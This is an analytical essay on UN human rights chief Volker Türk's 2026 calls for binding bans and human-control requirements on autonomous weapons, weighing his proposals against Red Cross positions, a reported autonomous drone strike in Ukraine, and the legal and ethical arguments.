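# Volker Türk's appeals for binding limits on autonomous weapons

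## Türk's office and his statements since 2023

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer, has been the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights since October 2022. As the UN's most senior human rights official, he leads the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) in Geneva. During 2026 he repeatedly asked governments to put legal limits on autonomous weapon systems, popularly known as "killer robots". He made his most detailed appeal on 13 November 2026, three days before states met in Geneva to discuss these weapons.

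An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force without human intervention after someone activates it. Typically, a computer compares readings from a camera, radar or heat sensor with a stored description of a target, and the weapon fires if they match. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) describes this as "sensor processing rather than human inputs". An armed drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and decides to strike, even if the drone can fly itself.

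Two bodies of law apply to autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, lets soldiers kill enemy fighters, but they must distinguish fighters from civilians and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. International human rights law protects individuals in peace as well as in war. Outside war it is far stricter about killing, and police may generally use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Most of the debate is about armies, but a police force or border guard could buy these weapons too.

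The November meeting was the seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states have restricted landmines, incendiary weapons and some other arms. The treaty has 128 parties, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). They hold a Review Conference about every five years and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Campaigners want a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or an added protocol that, unlike a declaration or code of conduct, obliges the states that join it to comply.

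### What a High Commissioner can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights in 1993. A High Commissioner can send staff to document abuses, report to the Human Rights Council (a body of 47 elected states, separate from OHCHR), advise governments on their laws, and appeal publicly to anyone. Türk cannot make or enforce law. He has no vote in the CCW, and his appeals do not bind its parties.

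In *HRC 62*, his annual report to the Council in June, Türk (2026) said that OHCHR had documented more than 1,000 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Sudan between January and May. He also announced an assessment mission to Lebanon "in agreement with the government". In September he promised to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce risks. OHCHR can thus count the dead with some authority, but it usually needs a government's consent to work on the ground, and it can only ask companies and armies to change their behavior. It also has limited money. Türk said in June that his office's needs for the whole year came to less than the world spends on weapons and soldiers in two hours.

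The General Assembly gave him a second term on 24 July 2026, by 144 votes to 10 with 13 abstentions. It runs from 12 October 2026 to 11 October 2030, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk* (2026). The Assembly first defeated an American motion to put the vote off by a week, and a Russian draft that would have kept Türk only until the end of December also failed. Israel opposed the renewal as well, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings*, and the American representative, Jeff Bartos, accused Secretary-General António Guterres, who had proposed it, of rushing the process. Farge (2026), in *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, a Reuters report, called the second term unprecedented. (Navi Pillay, who held the post from 2008 to 2014, got a two-year extension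 rather than a second full term.)

The 144 votes to keep Türk in office don't show that those states support his position on weapons. The opposition may matter more, because Russia and the United States both tried to block or shorten his term, and each can block a new binding instrument on autonomous weapons in the forum he is appealing to. Reuters' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that both have resisted such an instrument on the ground that existing law is enough, though that needn't be why they opposed Türk.

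### Artificial intelligence in 2023, Vienna in 2024

In February 2023, four months after taking office, Türk warned that recent advances in artificial intelligence put human dignity and human rights at serious risk, and he called on companies and governments to develop effective guardrails quickly. His appeal covered AI in general, hiring software as much as missiles. Citing it as an early call for a weapons treaty misreads it in light of the events of 2026.

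In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked states to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026, as UN News (2023) reported. They also spoke of "international red lines" for weapons. This appeal and its deadline were theirs, not Türk's, and he used the words "red lines" three years later about a different subject.

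In April 2024 Austria hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, which drew over 1,000 representatives, with 144 countries taking part, according to Human Rights Watch. The published speaker list names Peggy Hicks, a senior official, for OHCHR and does not include Türk, although he is Austrian and the subject falls within his field. Hicks's remarks belong to OHCHR's record rather than to his. The list doesn't establish what she asked for or whether Türk sent a written message to be read out. Any quotation from a Vienna address by Türk would need a text or recording to support it.

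The date of Türk's first explicit call for rules on autonomous weapons, as opposed to AI in general, is not established. His 2026 statements show what he was asking for by then, but not when he started. He addressed the Human Rights Council several times a year from 2023 through 2025, and spent a good deal of that time on war. Türk (2024), in *HRC56*, for instance, opened his June update with "the cruelty of war" and went on to bombed hospitals and children under fire. A call for limits on autonomous weapons could be in any of those speeches, or in his remarks to the General Assembly or the Security Council.

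### June 2026: human control

On 15 June 2026 Türk told the Council that the way states and armed groups wage war was changing. He said long-range drones had destroyed aid convoys and energy infrastructure in Sudan, and that he had seen the ruins of the infrastructure himself. Drones had terrorized civilians in Ukraine, and drone warfare was creating "a new circle of hell" in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Israel, Lebanon and Myanmar. He then said the UN had warned for years against the development of autonomous weapons, and that "this reality is now upon us".

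In a few lines, Türk called on states to consider the moral and legal questions, agree on a common approach that protects civilians, and return to diplomacy. In UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk Global Update*, which OHCHR also published, he said that states "must update legal frameworks to require human control and ensure accountability". He added that autonomous weapons "cannot become a license for atrocity crimes".

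This is a request for human control, the requirement that people understand, direct and answer for a use of force. Türk wanted it in law, but in this passage he proposed neither a prohibition nor a treaty. The term "legal frameworks" is broad enough that a government could rewrite its own military regulations and say it had done as he asked. The words "a common approach" suggest something international, though a non-binding political declaration would fit them too.

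Türk's restraint is slightly odd, because he had praised the convention against landmines a few minutes earlier. He told the Council that it had helped to cut landmine casualties by over 75 percent between 1999 and the early 2020s. He offered this as proof that human rights work gets results, but did not go on to ask for an equivalent treaty on autonomous weapons.

The evidence in the speech also only partly supports the request. The figure of more than 1,000 deaths in Sudan covers drone strikes in general, and Türk did not say that any of those drones had chosen its own target. A piloted drone is already under human control in the plainest sense, and its pilot can still kill civilians carelessly or deliberately. A rule requiring human control would do little about that without the accountability he mentioned in the same sentence. The Sudan figure is therefore good evidence of the harm drones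 are doing to civilians, but almost no evidence of how much worse autonomy would make it.

Quoting this speech takes some care because the UN also posts a machine-made transcript that contains errors. In the transcript, Türk says "We must update legal frameworks", but the published text has "They must". The difference matters because "they" are the states, which can change the law, while Türk and his staff cannot. The transcript also has drone warfare creating a "circle of health". The AFP report in Space War, *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*, confirms that the word was "hell".

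### September 2026: a prohibition

Türk next opened a Council session on 7 September, after reports alleging that fully autonomous drones launched by Russia had killed three Ukrainians in August. Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, said he was horrified, noted that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too, and joined calls for "the urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement".

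This is a request for a prohibition, and it is stronger than his request in June. A state can meet a demand for human control by adding or keeping a human in the system, but a prohibition would require it to give up the weapon. Read literally, the sentence is also very broad, because it covers weapons that *can* kill without human involvement, and many systems have an automatic mode that their operators may seldom or never use. I would be surprised if he had meant all of them, and he was more exact in November.

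## Which weapons he wants banned and what human control means

In his November appeal, Türk asked states to ban two kinds of weapon. According to UN News, these are autonomous weapons that themselves target people, "either by design or in practice", and weapons whose functions and effects their human users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. Under this proposal, a drone that targeted soldiers by their body heat would be illegal however well its operators understood it, while one that targeted radar stations would be illegal only if its operators couldn't tell what else it might attack.

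These two bans would leave many weapons legal, unlike his September demand for a ban on anything that can kill without human involvement. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and whose crew know exactly how it behaves, would probably be allowed. But the scope of the bans depends heavily on the words "fully" and "in practice", which may be a reporter's rather than Türk's, because UN News paraphrased the bans instead of quoting them.

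### Türk's bans and the Red Cross's

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for nearly the same two bans. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, stressed to reporters in August that the organisation was not trying to outlaw every autonomous weapon. *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, an AFP report (Larson, 2026), gives his two categories as "unpredictable" weapons, whose operators cannot adequately predict the effects of using force, and "anti-personnel" weapons, which directly target human beings. The ICRC and Guterres want restrictions on all other autonomous weapons, as they said in their joint appeal of 2023.

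Türk is stricter than Gisel on unpredictable weapons. Gisel said "adequately", and an army can argue about what is adequate for a given mission. Türk wants users to understand the weapon fully and be able to explain it. Taken literally, his standard would ban nearly every weapon that recognises targets with a neural network, because engineers can measure how often such a network errs but usually can't say why it labelled a particular image a tank. It might even ban some ordinary guided missiles, because few soldiers fully understand how the seeker works. States drafting a treaty would have to settle for less than "fully", which would bring them close to the Red Cross's wording.

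Türk's pairing of "functions and effects" is more useful. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Predictability can mean knowing either the process by which the system works or the outcome. Suppose a weapon fires at any engine above a certain temperature. Its operator may fully understand the mechanism and still not know whether the next hot engine on the road will belong to a tank or a school bus. Türk's ban would cover this weapon because the operator cannot predict its effects. But the same weapon would be quite predictable in an empty desert. This makes it hard to ban a *kind of weapon* for being unpredictable, since its predictability depends so much on where someone uses it.

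For weapons that target people, the phrase "in practice" covers more than the wording some campaigners use. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, has asked for a ban on systems "designed to target humans". An army could evade that ban by buying a drone designed to target vehicles and later loading a description of a person. The phrase "in practice" would cover that drone, and it could also cover one that was meant for vehicles but regularly mistook people for them.

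Gisel's phrase "directly target" probably covers no more weapons than the Red Cross's category does. The phrase describes what a weapon does, whatever its designers intended, and the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons likewise covers weapons that armies use against people as well as those designed for that purpose. Neither Türk nor Gisel explicitly addressed a weapon that aims at an object and kills the people inside.

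### What an investigator could check

Almost any government can say it favours human control, because somebody always switches the weapon on. The requirement becomes useful when an inspector or a court can use evidence to check whether it has been met.

If an army sends out a drone to find and destroy tanks, an investigator could begin by asking whether the operator had trained on the system, had seen how often it confused tanks with tractors, and had recent information about who was in the area. The target description loaded into the drone also matters, since "tanks" is much narrower than "vehicles". The mission file would show how large an area the drone could search and for how long, and ten minutes over an empty valley is very different from six hours over a town. The investigator would then ask how long the drone took to attack a tank after finding it, and whether the operator could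 see the drone's images during that time. If she had an abort command, the investigator would also check whether it worked and whether it would have worked while the enemy was jamming the radio.

Having time to intervene and being able to stop an attack matter because a lawful attack can become unlawful after launch. In UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls*, Gisel gave the examples of a combatant who surrenders or is wounded, and so gains protection from attack, and of civilians who enter the area. If nobody can recall the drone, it will attack based on what was true when it took off.

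The design of older weapons largely limited the area, duration and target types of their attacks. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) points out that sensor-triggered weapons have existed for years, but that most were defensive, often fixed in one place with their operator beside them, and could attack only a few types of target. Newer systems can cover more ground for longer, with target descriptions that are more complex or that change, so someone has to impose the limits deliberately.

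One kind of limit can partly make up for the lack of another. The crew of an anti-missile gun have no time to approve each shot, but the gun covers a small patch of sky and fires at very few kinds of object. The operator of a drone that roams for hours is not under the same time pressure and should have more chance to step in. A single rule such as "thirty seconds of review before every strike" would therefore be hard to write. SIPRI (2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, instead breaks human control down into who, what, when and how, and treats the type and degree of control as something to work out for practical use.

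Campaigners usually call the requirement "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe it as a demand that all weapon systems, including autonomous ones, remain under such control, and they discuss both the quality of human involvement and which decisions only human operators should make. Government experts working under the CCW preferred "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in their draft. The draft combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasises the human role, an approach that Bonnie Docherty welcomed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

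The two phrases are somewhat at odds. "Meaningful" sets a minimum that an officer who clicks "yes" to everything never meets. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary, which suits the anti-missile gun but also lets a hard-pressed commander claim that the context required very little. The draft calls for judgement as well as control. These are separate requirements, since a commander can judge an attack with great care and then give up control by launching a weapon that nobody can call back.

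Türk used neither phrase in the passages on autonomous weapons in his June and September speeches, and neither appears in UN News' account of his November appeal. In June he wanted laws "to require human control". In September he objected to killing "without human involvement", which is a weaker test because the person who switches a weapon on is involved. In November he said that human judgement and responsibility must stay at the centre of decisions to use force. His wording is closest to that of the Red Cross, whose president told the Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put hostilities beyond "the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). Saying that he demanded "meaningful human control" in these appeals attributes the campaigners' term to him.

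### Five test cases

A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous, because the pilot finds the target and decides to fire. The ban on autonomous weapons that target people therefore doesn't apply, and the ban on weapons that users can't understand wouldn't normally apply either. This is true even if the pilot deliberately kills civilians, which is already a war crime.

Drones that steer themselves to a target a person chose are already common in the war in Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision is now used on a large scale in the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks onto a target its operator has picked. The drone applies force by itself but does not select the target, so it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

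That holds if the operator picked out one object, say the second truck in a column, but not if she picked the column and left the drone to choose a truck. Corvinak (2025), a Hungarian publication, explains "select" as a decision within a given group, and on that reading the drone has selected its target. Türk's wording doesn't specify how precise the person's choice has to be. This is a serious gap, because an army can switch from one arrangement to the other with a software update.

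A ship's anti-missile gun detects missiles and fires at them without waiting for approval once its crew switch it to automatic. That makes it an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, which Gisel shares. A draft resolution of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, excludes automatic systems that carry out a programmed process, so it would arguably exclude the gun.

Which definition is right hardly matters for Türk's purposes. The gun aims at missiles, so it isn't designed to target people, and a trained crew on the open sea can predict fairly well what it will do. Near a civilian airport, the crew might be less sure that it would never mistake an airliner for a missile. The ban on unpredictable weapons could then apply, depending on how strictly states interpret "fully".

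The wording does not settle whether an autonomous anti-tank weapon targets people "in practice". The weapon searches for armoured vehicles and has no stored description of a human being, so by design it targets an object. But each time it works as intended, it is likely to kill the vehicle's crew of three or four.

If Türk's ban covered autonomous weapons aimed at any crewed tank, ship or aircraft, the rest of his proposal would have little left to regulate. The landmine convention he praised in June suggests a narrower reading. It bans mines designed to be set off by a person but not anti-vehicle mines, although these kill the people in the vehicle. The Red Cross's phrase "directly target human beings" also seems to exclude anti-tank weapons. Türk's words are more naturally read the same way, because the sensor picks out the tank and the crew die as a result. But a government could argue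 the opposite in good faith, so a treaty would need a sentence to settle the point.

**An officer approves each name on a machine-made target list in seconds.** Software searches phone records and surveillance footage and proposes people to kill. An officer who receives a hundred names an hour has 36 seconds for each. After approval, a human crew carries out the strike with an ordinary aircraft and bomb.

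Neither ban clearly applies, because a list isn't a weapon and a person has approved every strike. But the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Türk's principle that a machine must never have the power to decide whether someone lives, because an officer with 36 seconds can do little except trust the software. It would also fail most of an investigator's checks on human control, starting with what the officer knew about the person on the screen. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, uses its title for AI that directs weapons with minimal human oversight, a broader category than weapons that fire by themselves. Türk's bans are narrower. Using the list would violate his principle, but a state could sign a treaty containing both bans and continue to use it.

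### Are autonomous weapons already in use?

In June, Türk said of lethal autonomous weapons that "this reality is now upon us", and then talked about drones. As quoted by Space War, he cited "mass casualties" in Ukraine, but his words don't show that any drone chose its own target, and neither do the Sudan deaths. Some of the coverage didn't distinguish between drones and autonomous weapons at all. The German broadcaster DW reported that Türk wanted a treaty to regulate "unmanned drones", which he had not asked for.

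His statement was still partly right. Gisel said in August 2026 that armies were already using weapons of this kind on the battlefield, in a wider range of surroundings than before. Ukraine says Russia tested autonomous drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia in May, a month before the speech. But in the report that quoted Gisel, AFP added that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. Weapons that do this are the kind Türk most wants to ban.

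The reports that "horrified" Türk in September concern a Russian strike that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Global Issues' *AI*, a reprint of UN News' story on the September speech, dates the deaths to "last month", meaning August, but that is when The New York Times published its investigation. Türk cannot have had this attack in mind in his June speech, which he gave three weeks before the strike.

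The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian specialists believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its computer was supposed to pick out a propane tank by itself. The drone failed to get around a building beside the station and exploded nearby.

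Three people certainly died in the attack. Meduza gives two reasons for thinking that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen or so in the group was sending out radio signals. This is fairly persuasive, but it doesn't prove that the drones could choose a target. A drone without a radio could fly to a set of coordinates and explode, as cruise missiles have done for decades.

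The better evidence was on the computer. Ukrainian officials said that the module in the drone was not encrypted, and that experts had found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the system had been trained to attack. If that is accurate, the drone was built to select targets, but the account comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, confirmed from photographs that the part was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars, but this does not show what the software did.

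Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) states it as fact in its headline. But Semafor, Meduza and The Insider were all repeating the same New York Times investigation, so together they are no stronger as evidence than that one article. The day after that article appeared, UN Geneva was still writing of "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield. The claim that the drone was built to choose its final target seems probable, and Türk was careful to speak of reports.

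Even if every detail is correct, the strike is an awkward example for his proposal. The drone was searching for propane tanks, so it did not target people by design, and it killed three people because it missed. It targeted people "in practice" only on a very broad reading. The ban on weapons that users cannot predict and control fits much better, since whoever launched the drone could not correct its course or call it off. Even so, a person had first decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

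## The argument that a machine must not decide to kill

In November, according to UN News, Türk also argued that machines do not understand the value of human life, cannot assess context as people can, and cannot make the complex judgements that international law requires. These claims, like his insistence on human responsibility, are meant to support his principle that a machine must never decide whether someone lives.

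Not all of these reasons support a permanent ban. Whether a machine can assess a situation or apply a legal rule depends on how good the machine is, and machines improve. On those grounds alone, Türk could conclude only that machines must not decide yet. A permanent ban has to rest mainly on his claims that a machine doesn't understand what a life is worth and that no person answers for the death, because these depend much less on performance.

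### A soldier who is trying to surrender

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a wood for enemy soldiers, and one of the soldiers wants to surrender. He has dropped his rifle and is limping into a clearing with one arm raised, because he can't lift the other. The army could lawfully have killed him a minute ago, but it can't now that he is surrendering.

The duty to distinguish lawful targets from everyone else protects a soldier who is surrendering as it protects civilians. He has only an awkward gesture to show that his intention has changed. His uniform, body heat and position are almost the same as before, so a stored description of an enemy soldier would probably still match him. The ICRC (2026) considers attacks on people especially difficult to carry out lawfully because of rapid changes like this.

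If there were a family in a hut beside the clearing, the rule of proportionality would also apply, and the law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military gain. Killing a general might justify a risk to the family that killing a private wouldn't, and how much the general matters depends on the state of the battle, which a camera over the wood can't show. The rule of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if they learn that the law protects the target. In the case of the man in the clearing, taking precautions might only mean waiting ten seconds to see what he does with his arm.

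An army lawyer could reply that these rules bind people, and that none of them requires the weapon to judge anything. An artillery shell can't recognise a surrender either, and that doesn't make artillery illegal, because the commander makes the judgements before firing. This reply defeats Türk's point about legal judgement as a general claim about machines.

Commanders who launch an autonomous weapon can be said to make the decision to kill only if they know enough in advance. A commander who shells a trench judges one place at one moment, but one who sends a drone over a wood for six hours approves attacks on whoever turns up, and can't weigh the risk to a family in a hut that nobody has seen yet. The drone also has its camera on the target when it fires. A soldier with the same view would have to hold fire, and it would be strange if the army could escape that duty by replacing the soldier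 with a drone.

### The same man at a border post

Suppose that some months after a war ends, a man carrying something long walks towards a border post at night. International human rights law now governs what the guards may do. In war, soldiers may attack an enemy fighter because he is one, even if he is asleep. Police may not attack anyone simply for belonging to a category, so a machine that fires when a person matches a stored description is badly suited to lawful policing.

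Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), sets out three conditions the guards must meet. Force must be necessary, so they need good reason to think he threatens someone. Lethal force must be a last resort, so they should shout, take cover or wait if any of that would be enough. Force must also be proportionate to the threat. The man's own life counts here, whereas under the battlefield rule of proportionality only harm to civilians counts.

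The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee (2025), in *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain*, warned that an AI system could mistake a disabled person's assistive device, such as a crutch, for a weapon. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine couldn't talk to the person to calm the situation. The person might not know how to behave in front of a machine, and the software might then classify their fear as a threat.

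A robot never has to shoot first to save itself, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. A supporter of armed robots could argue that it can therefore give warnings through a loudspeaker and be more patient than a frightened guard. But the same fact removes most of the reasons for arming it. The robot could lawfully kill only to save somebody else, such as a hostage, and those cases require very hard judgements. Türk's claims about context and legal judgement are therefore stronger for policing than for war.

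### Ninety-nine fighters and ninety-nine civilians

Even a very accurate system can pick out as many civilians as fighters. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, a system that is right 99% of the time about both groups would flag 99 fighters. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,900 civilians, or 99 people. Half of the people on its list would be civilians, because the town has so many more civilians than fighters.

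A human with the same error rate would do no better. The calculation is therefore no special objection to machines, but it is a good reason to limit where anyone uses a method like this. The results vary a great deal with the circumstances:

| Among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fighters, 99% accuracy | 99 | 99 |
| 100 fighters, 99.9% accuracy | about 100 | about 10 |
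| 5,000 fighters, 99% accuracy | 4,950 | 50 |
| 100 fighters, two independent checks at 99% accuracy | about 98 | about 1 |

The two checks are a strong argument for human control only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. In that case, a person who reviewed the machine's list would remove nearly all the civilians. But the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in asking for clearer requirements, told government experts that people increasingly defer to a machine's suggestions as it becomes more autonomous, and that their control can become "nominal" (GCSP, 2024). If the reviewer let through nine in ten of the machine's mistakes, about 89 civilians would stay on the list. A second machine would do as well as a person if it made mistakes in different cases from the first.

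An army can copy the same software into thousands of drones. If that software mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a tank, every drone will have the same flaw, whereas a thousand soldiers are unlikely to all make that mistake.

### How long machines will be worse than people

Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that an autonomous weapon could ever interpret contextual information about people as accurately as a person does. One of its reasons is that a system without emotions couldn't predict people's emotions. This isn't convincing, because software without emotions can predict which of a phone company's customers are about to leave in anger. AI has also improved very quickly. Ordinary AI models can now describe what the people in a photograph are doing, and they could recognize a man with both hands up with little difficulty.

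The man in the clearing is a harder test. A drone's computer may be much smaller than those that run the best models, the picture may be dark or full of smoke, and the enemy has good reason to fool the system, including by pretending to surrender. An army would have to measure how its weapon performed in those conditions before anyone could sensibly trust it. But these are engineering problems, and it would be rash to base a permanent rule on the assumption that nobody will solve them.

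Human soldiers don't always meet a high standard either. They sometimes kill prisoners out of anger, fire at shapes out of fear, and make worse decisions after two nights without sleep, and a machine does none of this. At an earlier round of CCW talks, according to NDTV, the United States also pointed out that autonomous weapons might hit targets more precisely than people do. Precision is a separate advantage, because a perfectly precise drone could still kill a man who is surrendering.

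If a machine told civilians from fighters more reliably than tired soldiers do, the rule of precaution would favour using it. Türk's proposed ban on weapons that target people would still forbid an army to use it.

Human Rights Watch replies that people also violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but uphold them every day too, and can understand and face the consequences when they don't. This is true, but it doesn't show that soldiers would kill fewer civilians than autonomous weapons would. A better reply is that soldiers can refuse orders. An officer who orders a massacre needs people to carry it out, and some of them may miss on purpose or report him, whereas drones programmed for the same massacre would not refuse. Autonomous weapons might therefore prevent killings by panicked soldiers but make deliberate atrocities easier, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. The second effect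 gives some support to Türk's warning in June about a "license for atrocity crimes".

### The value of a life

Türk's claim that machines do not understand the value of human life would apply even to machines that made no mistakes. Human Rights Watch develops the claim into an argument about dignity, saying that a machine cannot respect the life it takes because it is not a living being, and that its algorithms reduce a person to data points. On this view, an army wrongs an enemy soldier if it lets a machine choose him as a target, even when it may lawfully kill him.

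Humanitarian organisations often make this argument. According to L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, they stress the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. The ICRC defends its proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people partly on ethical grounds and partly as a way to protect civilians and fighters who are out of combat. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, an essay on the Red Cross's law blog, the Jesuit Owuamanam (2026) adds that the main victims of automated force will be people who can neither make such weapons nor defend themselves against them. This objection concerns fairness between countries and would still apply if machines understood the value of life.

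An obvious objection to this argument is that death by shell or mine is no more dignified than death by an autonomous weapon. A mine kills whoever steps on it. A shell has no understanding of what it hits, and the crew who fired it may be twenty kilometres away and never learn whom they killed.

Türk's supporters could say that the commander who fired the shell chose the trench and accepted that the men in it would die, whereas nobody chose the particular man whom the drone picked out. This difference is real but fairly small, because the commander didn't choose a particular man either. The landmine convention is a precedent for arguments about harm more than for arguments about dignity, because the Red Cross attributes the ban on anti-personnel mines to their indiscriminate effects.

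Following the dignity argument can also lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill twenty civilians in a battle and machines would kill ten. Taken literally, Türk's "never" means sending the soldiers even though ten more civilians would die, and it is hard to believe those ten would think this served their dignity.

But few people would let software sentence prisoners to death, even if it made fewer mistakes than juries. A prisoner is in the state's power, and most of us think the state owes him a hearing from someone who understands what it is about to do. The same reasoning applies fairly well to the man at the border post, but less well to an armed unit in a trench, where nobody gets a hearing and the realistic alternative to a drone is often artillery.

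Lawyers sometimes connect dignity with the Martens clause, an old provision that invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. The Advisory Committee reported that supporters of a ban think autonomous weapons could violate the clause, while others see it as a basis for regulation instead, and some question its legal value. The dignity argument is therefore a moral reason to make new law, but it is doubtful whether it shows what existing law forbids.

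### Who answers for the death

Suppose an autonomous drone kills a man who is surrendering. The drone can't stand trial. Its operator meant to attack fighters, the programmer wrote the code two years earlier, and the commander had a report that the tests had gone well. A war crime usually requires intent or something close to it, so a court might convict none of them. Human Rights Watch calls this an accountability gap. It argues that prosecutors would struggle to hold an operator liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine she cannot understand, and that civil suits against programmers would also be difficult.

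Opponents of this argument reply that commanders already answer for the weapons they use. A commander who sends an unpredictable drone over a crowded town is reckless, much as one who shells the town without looking is. Honest human mistakes also leave a gap in responsibility. A soldier who shoots a man because he reasonably mistook a raised arm for the start of a grenade throw has probably committed no crime.

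In the town of 10,000, a commander who knows that the system is wrong 1% of the time knows roughly how many civilians it will flag, though not which ones. If he attacks everyone on the list, he can't call the 99 civilian deaths unforeseeable. So the gap is small when people have tested a weapon in the conditions where they use it, and wide when nobody can predict what it will do. This is a strong argument for Türk's proposed ban on weapons that their users cannot understand and predict, but a much weaker one for his proposed ban on weapons that target people, since some of those could be quite predictable.

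A state can also owe reparations when no individual is guilty. The Advisory Committee noted that government experts in the CCW had agreed by consensus that a state is responsible for its unlawful acts, including any that involve autonomous weapons. The committee still doubted that rules written for human conduct would cover a system whose actions no one can predict, and said this discussion was only beginning. The doubt seems somewhat overdone for ordinary cases, since a state can hardly deny responsibility for a drone its own soldiers launched.

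Insisting on a responsible person can do harm if she has no real control. An officer who has 36 seconds for each name on a target list becomes answerable on paper when she approves a name, and her superiors could blame her for a choice that the software had in effect already made. Türk's argument therefore needs both of the things he asked for, judgement and responsibility.

### From Heyns's moratorium to the 2025 study

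UN human rights experts were making arguments like Türk's long before he took office. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, gave the UN Human Rights Council a report on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". He was the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert rather than a member of OHCHR's staff. Human Rights Watch (2024) calls his report the first UN report on autonomous weapons.

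Heyns doubted that such robots could comply with the law and that anyone would properly answer for the people they killed. He also questioned whether robots should have power over life and death at all, though he granted that they would not kill out of revenge, panic or fear. He recommended an immediate moratorium while states worked out an international framework, and he wanted the High Commissioner at the time to convene a panel of experts.

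The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, addressed autonomous weapons in its General Comment 36 in 2018. According to Human Rights Watch, the committee recommended that states not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or in peace, unless their use conforms with the right to life. The recommendation leaves open whether any such weapon could meet that condition.

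In resolution 51/22, the UN Human Rights Council (2022) asked its Advisory Committee, a body of independent experts, to study the human rights implications of new military technologies. The Council adopted it by consensus on 7 October 2022, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The resulting study (A/HRC/60/63, July 2025) covers topics from brain implants for soldiers to the command of nuclear weapons, but has only a few pages on autonomous weapons.

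The committee recommended that states categorically ensure that nobody develops or deploys autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and that they adopt clear and binding rules. It also found human rights largely missing from the expert talks under the CCW and wanted states to include them. It cited Heyns's report when it asked whether decisions by machines are compatible with human rights principles.

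Heyns had wanted a pause and the committee a lasting condition, but neither recommended Türk's outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the committee's rule, a state could in principle keep such a weapon if people had meaningful control over it. Türk can fairly cite both as support for human control, but the Red Cross is a much closer ally on the ban.

India had already told the committee of its concerns about the subject. When the Council discussed the study on 25 September 2025, the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025) objected again, this time arguing that human control was a matter for the CCW. India was objecting more to the forum than to the reasoning, but the choice of forum matters a great deal because the CCW decides by consensus.

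## Why he wants a treaty, and what states decided in November 2026

In his appeal of 13 November, Türk urged states to agree on a treaty. UN News reported that he gave two reasons for hurrying: the rapid pace of technological development and the risk that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. He gave a third reason, accountability, in his June speech.

The speed of technological change is a good reason to act early, but not obviously a reason to prefer a treaty to a code of conduct. Governments can write a code in months and revise it every year, whereas the CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without producing a binding rule. A treaty can keep up with the technology only if its rules don't depend on technical details. A ban on weapons whose effects their users can't predict will probably still make sense in 2040, but a limit on the type of chip would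 be out of date before many states had ratified it.

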